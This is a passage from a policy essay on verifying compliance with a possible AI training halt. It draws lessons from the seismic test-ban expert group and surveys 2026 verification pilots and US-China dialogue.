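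Harack and colleagues make a good case that Daley's loop is not inevitable, but their answer depends on equipment that nobody has yet built at scale or tested against a determined government. Their answer also would not settle what level of verification is adequate. They consider how certain a government must be of its rival's compliance to be a political choice, as does Daley.

### Twenty years of tests before a treaty

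Daley hopes joint testing can slow the loop by giving both sides the same facts before they take fixed positions. The main precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested a worldwide seismic network from 1976 to 1996.

The idea of a permanent group came from two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, who decided after a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973 that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. In July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up the group and asked it to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data.

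Console, an Italian seismologist who belonged to the group, lists experts from 27 countries who attended its first few sessions. They came from both sides of the Cold War and from countries outside the two alliances, such as India, Sweden and Egypt. The Soviet Union apparently missed the first session but soon joined, and a Chinese expert was taking part by 1986.

In its early trials, analysts measured each signal by hand and sent the results by telex over the network that weather services used. Three much larger tests followed, mostly using natural earthquakes:

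| Test | Data | Where analysts processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Brief measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and size | Up to four experimental centres |
| 1991 | The same measurements, plus full recordings of the ground's movement | Up to four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Live seismic data at first, and later data on underwater sound, infrasound and radioactivity | One prototype centre in Arlington |

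The design changed as faster links made it practical to send full recordings to one centre, where analysts could check them together. The 1991 network handled 3.1 megabytes a day, and today's network handles 36 gigabytes, nearly 12,000 times as much.

More than 50 countries took part in the third test. The Arlington centre collected data from over 200 facilities and published reviewed bulletins of 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. The plan was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations. The CTBT negotiators kept this structure but changed the numbers to 50 and 120. They also kept the idea of a single data centre and modelled the treaty's other three networks on the seismic one. The Arlington centre's software had moved to Vienna by early 2002, and many members of the group became CTBTO staff or national delegates.

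VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) explains that groups of scientific experts have no mandate to negotiate, and that the test-ban group kept its research separate from the political talks. This helped the group succeed, because it could keep working through years when governments had little interest in a test ban. Its formal link to the disarmament conference also gave governments a reason to send experts and pay for stations. Using earthquakes probably helped too, since countries could share recordings of them without revealing military secrets.

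The group did not produce agreement on how good verification had to be. Its third test was still running when the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Joint testing had produced a working network, but the senators argued about what standard verification should meet rather than about the network itself.

### Test sites for AI in 2026

The effort on AI verification is far smaller. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide were working on the problem full time and that total spending so far was below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, England, that develops verification equipment, and admits to a commercial interest in raising those numbers.

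Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system will copy the data passing over the network and repeat some of the chips' work to check that they are only running a finished model, not training one. In August, Milton described the pilot as still under construction.

Another company, Lucid Computing, is running the closest thing to an independent trial. It is installing equipment at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the equipment should confirm where the chips are, what kind of work they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's own team will try to defeat it, and Lucid will not see the team's plan in advance. Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails. The project is due to last 18 months and had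 produced no results when Lucid described it.

This arrangement is useful because in most of the published experiments on recognising training, the same researchers designed both the monitor and the disguises. An outside team has no reason to test the equipment leniently. But this team works for an institute funded by one government, and a rival government would want its own people to test the equipment too.

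The site is also tiny, with only 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would let an owner connect without registering them. Lucid says that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot detect work on undeclared chips.

One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. Over a year at a company with 100,000 H100s, a 10 percent error could hide a training run about 125 times MIRI's limit. Even if the project succeeds, then, a government would need other evidence.

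Lucid Computing also offers researchers free space for experiments at a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, though its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* doesn't guarantee that AI chips will be available there. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them (*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026)). So far, these projects have produced designs, prototypes and a method for independent testing, but none has shown that its equipment can withstand a government that wants to cheat.

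### What American and Chinese experts have done together

The experts who would matter most for a halt are American and Chinese, and they have mainly produced documents. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a shared glossary of AI terms in national security, published in 2024 and updated in January 2026, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading researchers from both countries have met five times since October 2023 and written joint technical assessments. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, reports that unofficial talks have quietly continued and covered confidence-building measures.

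Official contacts are newer and less certain. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, talks on AI were among the results of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, but at first only Beijing announced them as a formal outcome. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. In September China rejected a call from American AI leaders to slow down, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting*.

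Apparently, none of this has included a joint test of monitoring equipment. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the official talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything like arms control. That may be realistic, and it need not rule out a joint test, since the Group of Scientific Experts ran its tests without negotiating. The glossary is a sensible start, but closer to the group's early agreement on how to report a signal than to any of its three large tests.

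### Does joint testing carry over?

The main objection is that training may become more efficient too quickly. If it becomes three times as efficient each year, the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of about five during Lucid's 18 months. Over 20 years, it would fall by a factor of more than three billion, so a detection limit measured at the start of a long programme would be useless by the end.

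Other results would last longer, such as whether a seal shows tampering, how much a set of records reveals, and which innocent faults look like cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues for studying such faults before a treaty starts, because when a reading doesn't match, nobody can tell at first whether the cause is a violation or a malfunction. A cheat could blame the equipment, while a suspicious government could treat every fault as a violation and bring the agreement down. Two governments that had seen the same faults in a joint test would have less to argue about.

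Joint testing would be harder for AI in one respect, because a government would not show a rival its best methods of defeating security equipment, whereas seismologists could share earthquake records freely. Daley suggests that a panel with security clearance, or one that both sides trust, could handle the sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions and their uncertainty. Each government could also attack the same equipment privately and announce only whether it still trusted the design. The shared tests could use public models and data on a cluster that does no secret work, much as the seismologists used earthquakes.

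The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a faster precedent. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, and by the end of 1990 the 1974 treaty on large tests was in force, with new rules for verifying it. Milton wants Britain to host similar experiments for AI, and international ones to take place in 2027. Britain could also begin alone. Around 1990 it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

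David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools to check what they are doing are not ready. Better tools would let them reopen. David is not an expert, but the point fits MIRI's draft, under which owners would have to switch off chips that inspectors could not monitor well enough. Data-centre owners would then have a strong reason to help the tools pass their tests, a reason that Soviet and American weapons laboratories never had.

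Joint testing before an agreement carries over to AI, but as short experiments that governments repeat every year or so rather than as a 20-year programme. The United States and China could start with one small cluster and one claim, for example that its chips did no training for a month. Before the test, each government should write down what detection rate, false-alarm rate and loss of secrecy it would accept. Otherwise a good result could still be judged inadequate, as happened to the seismic network in 1999, when US senators were free to choose their standard after seeing the evidence.
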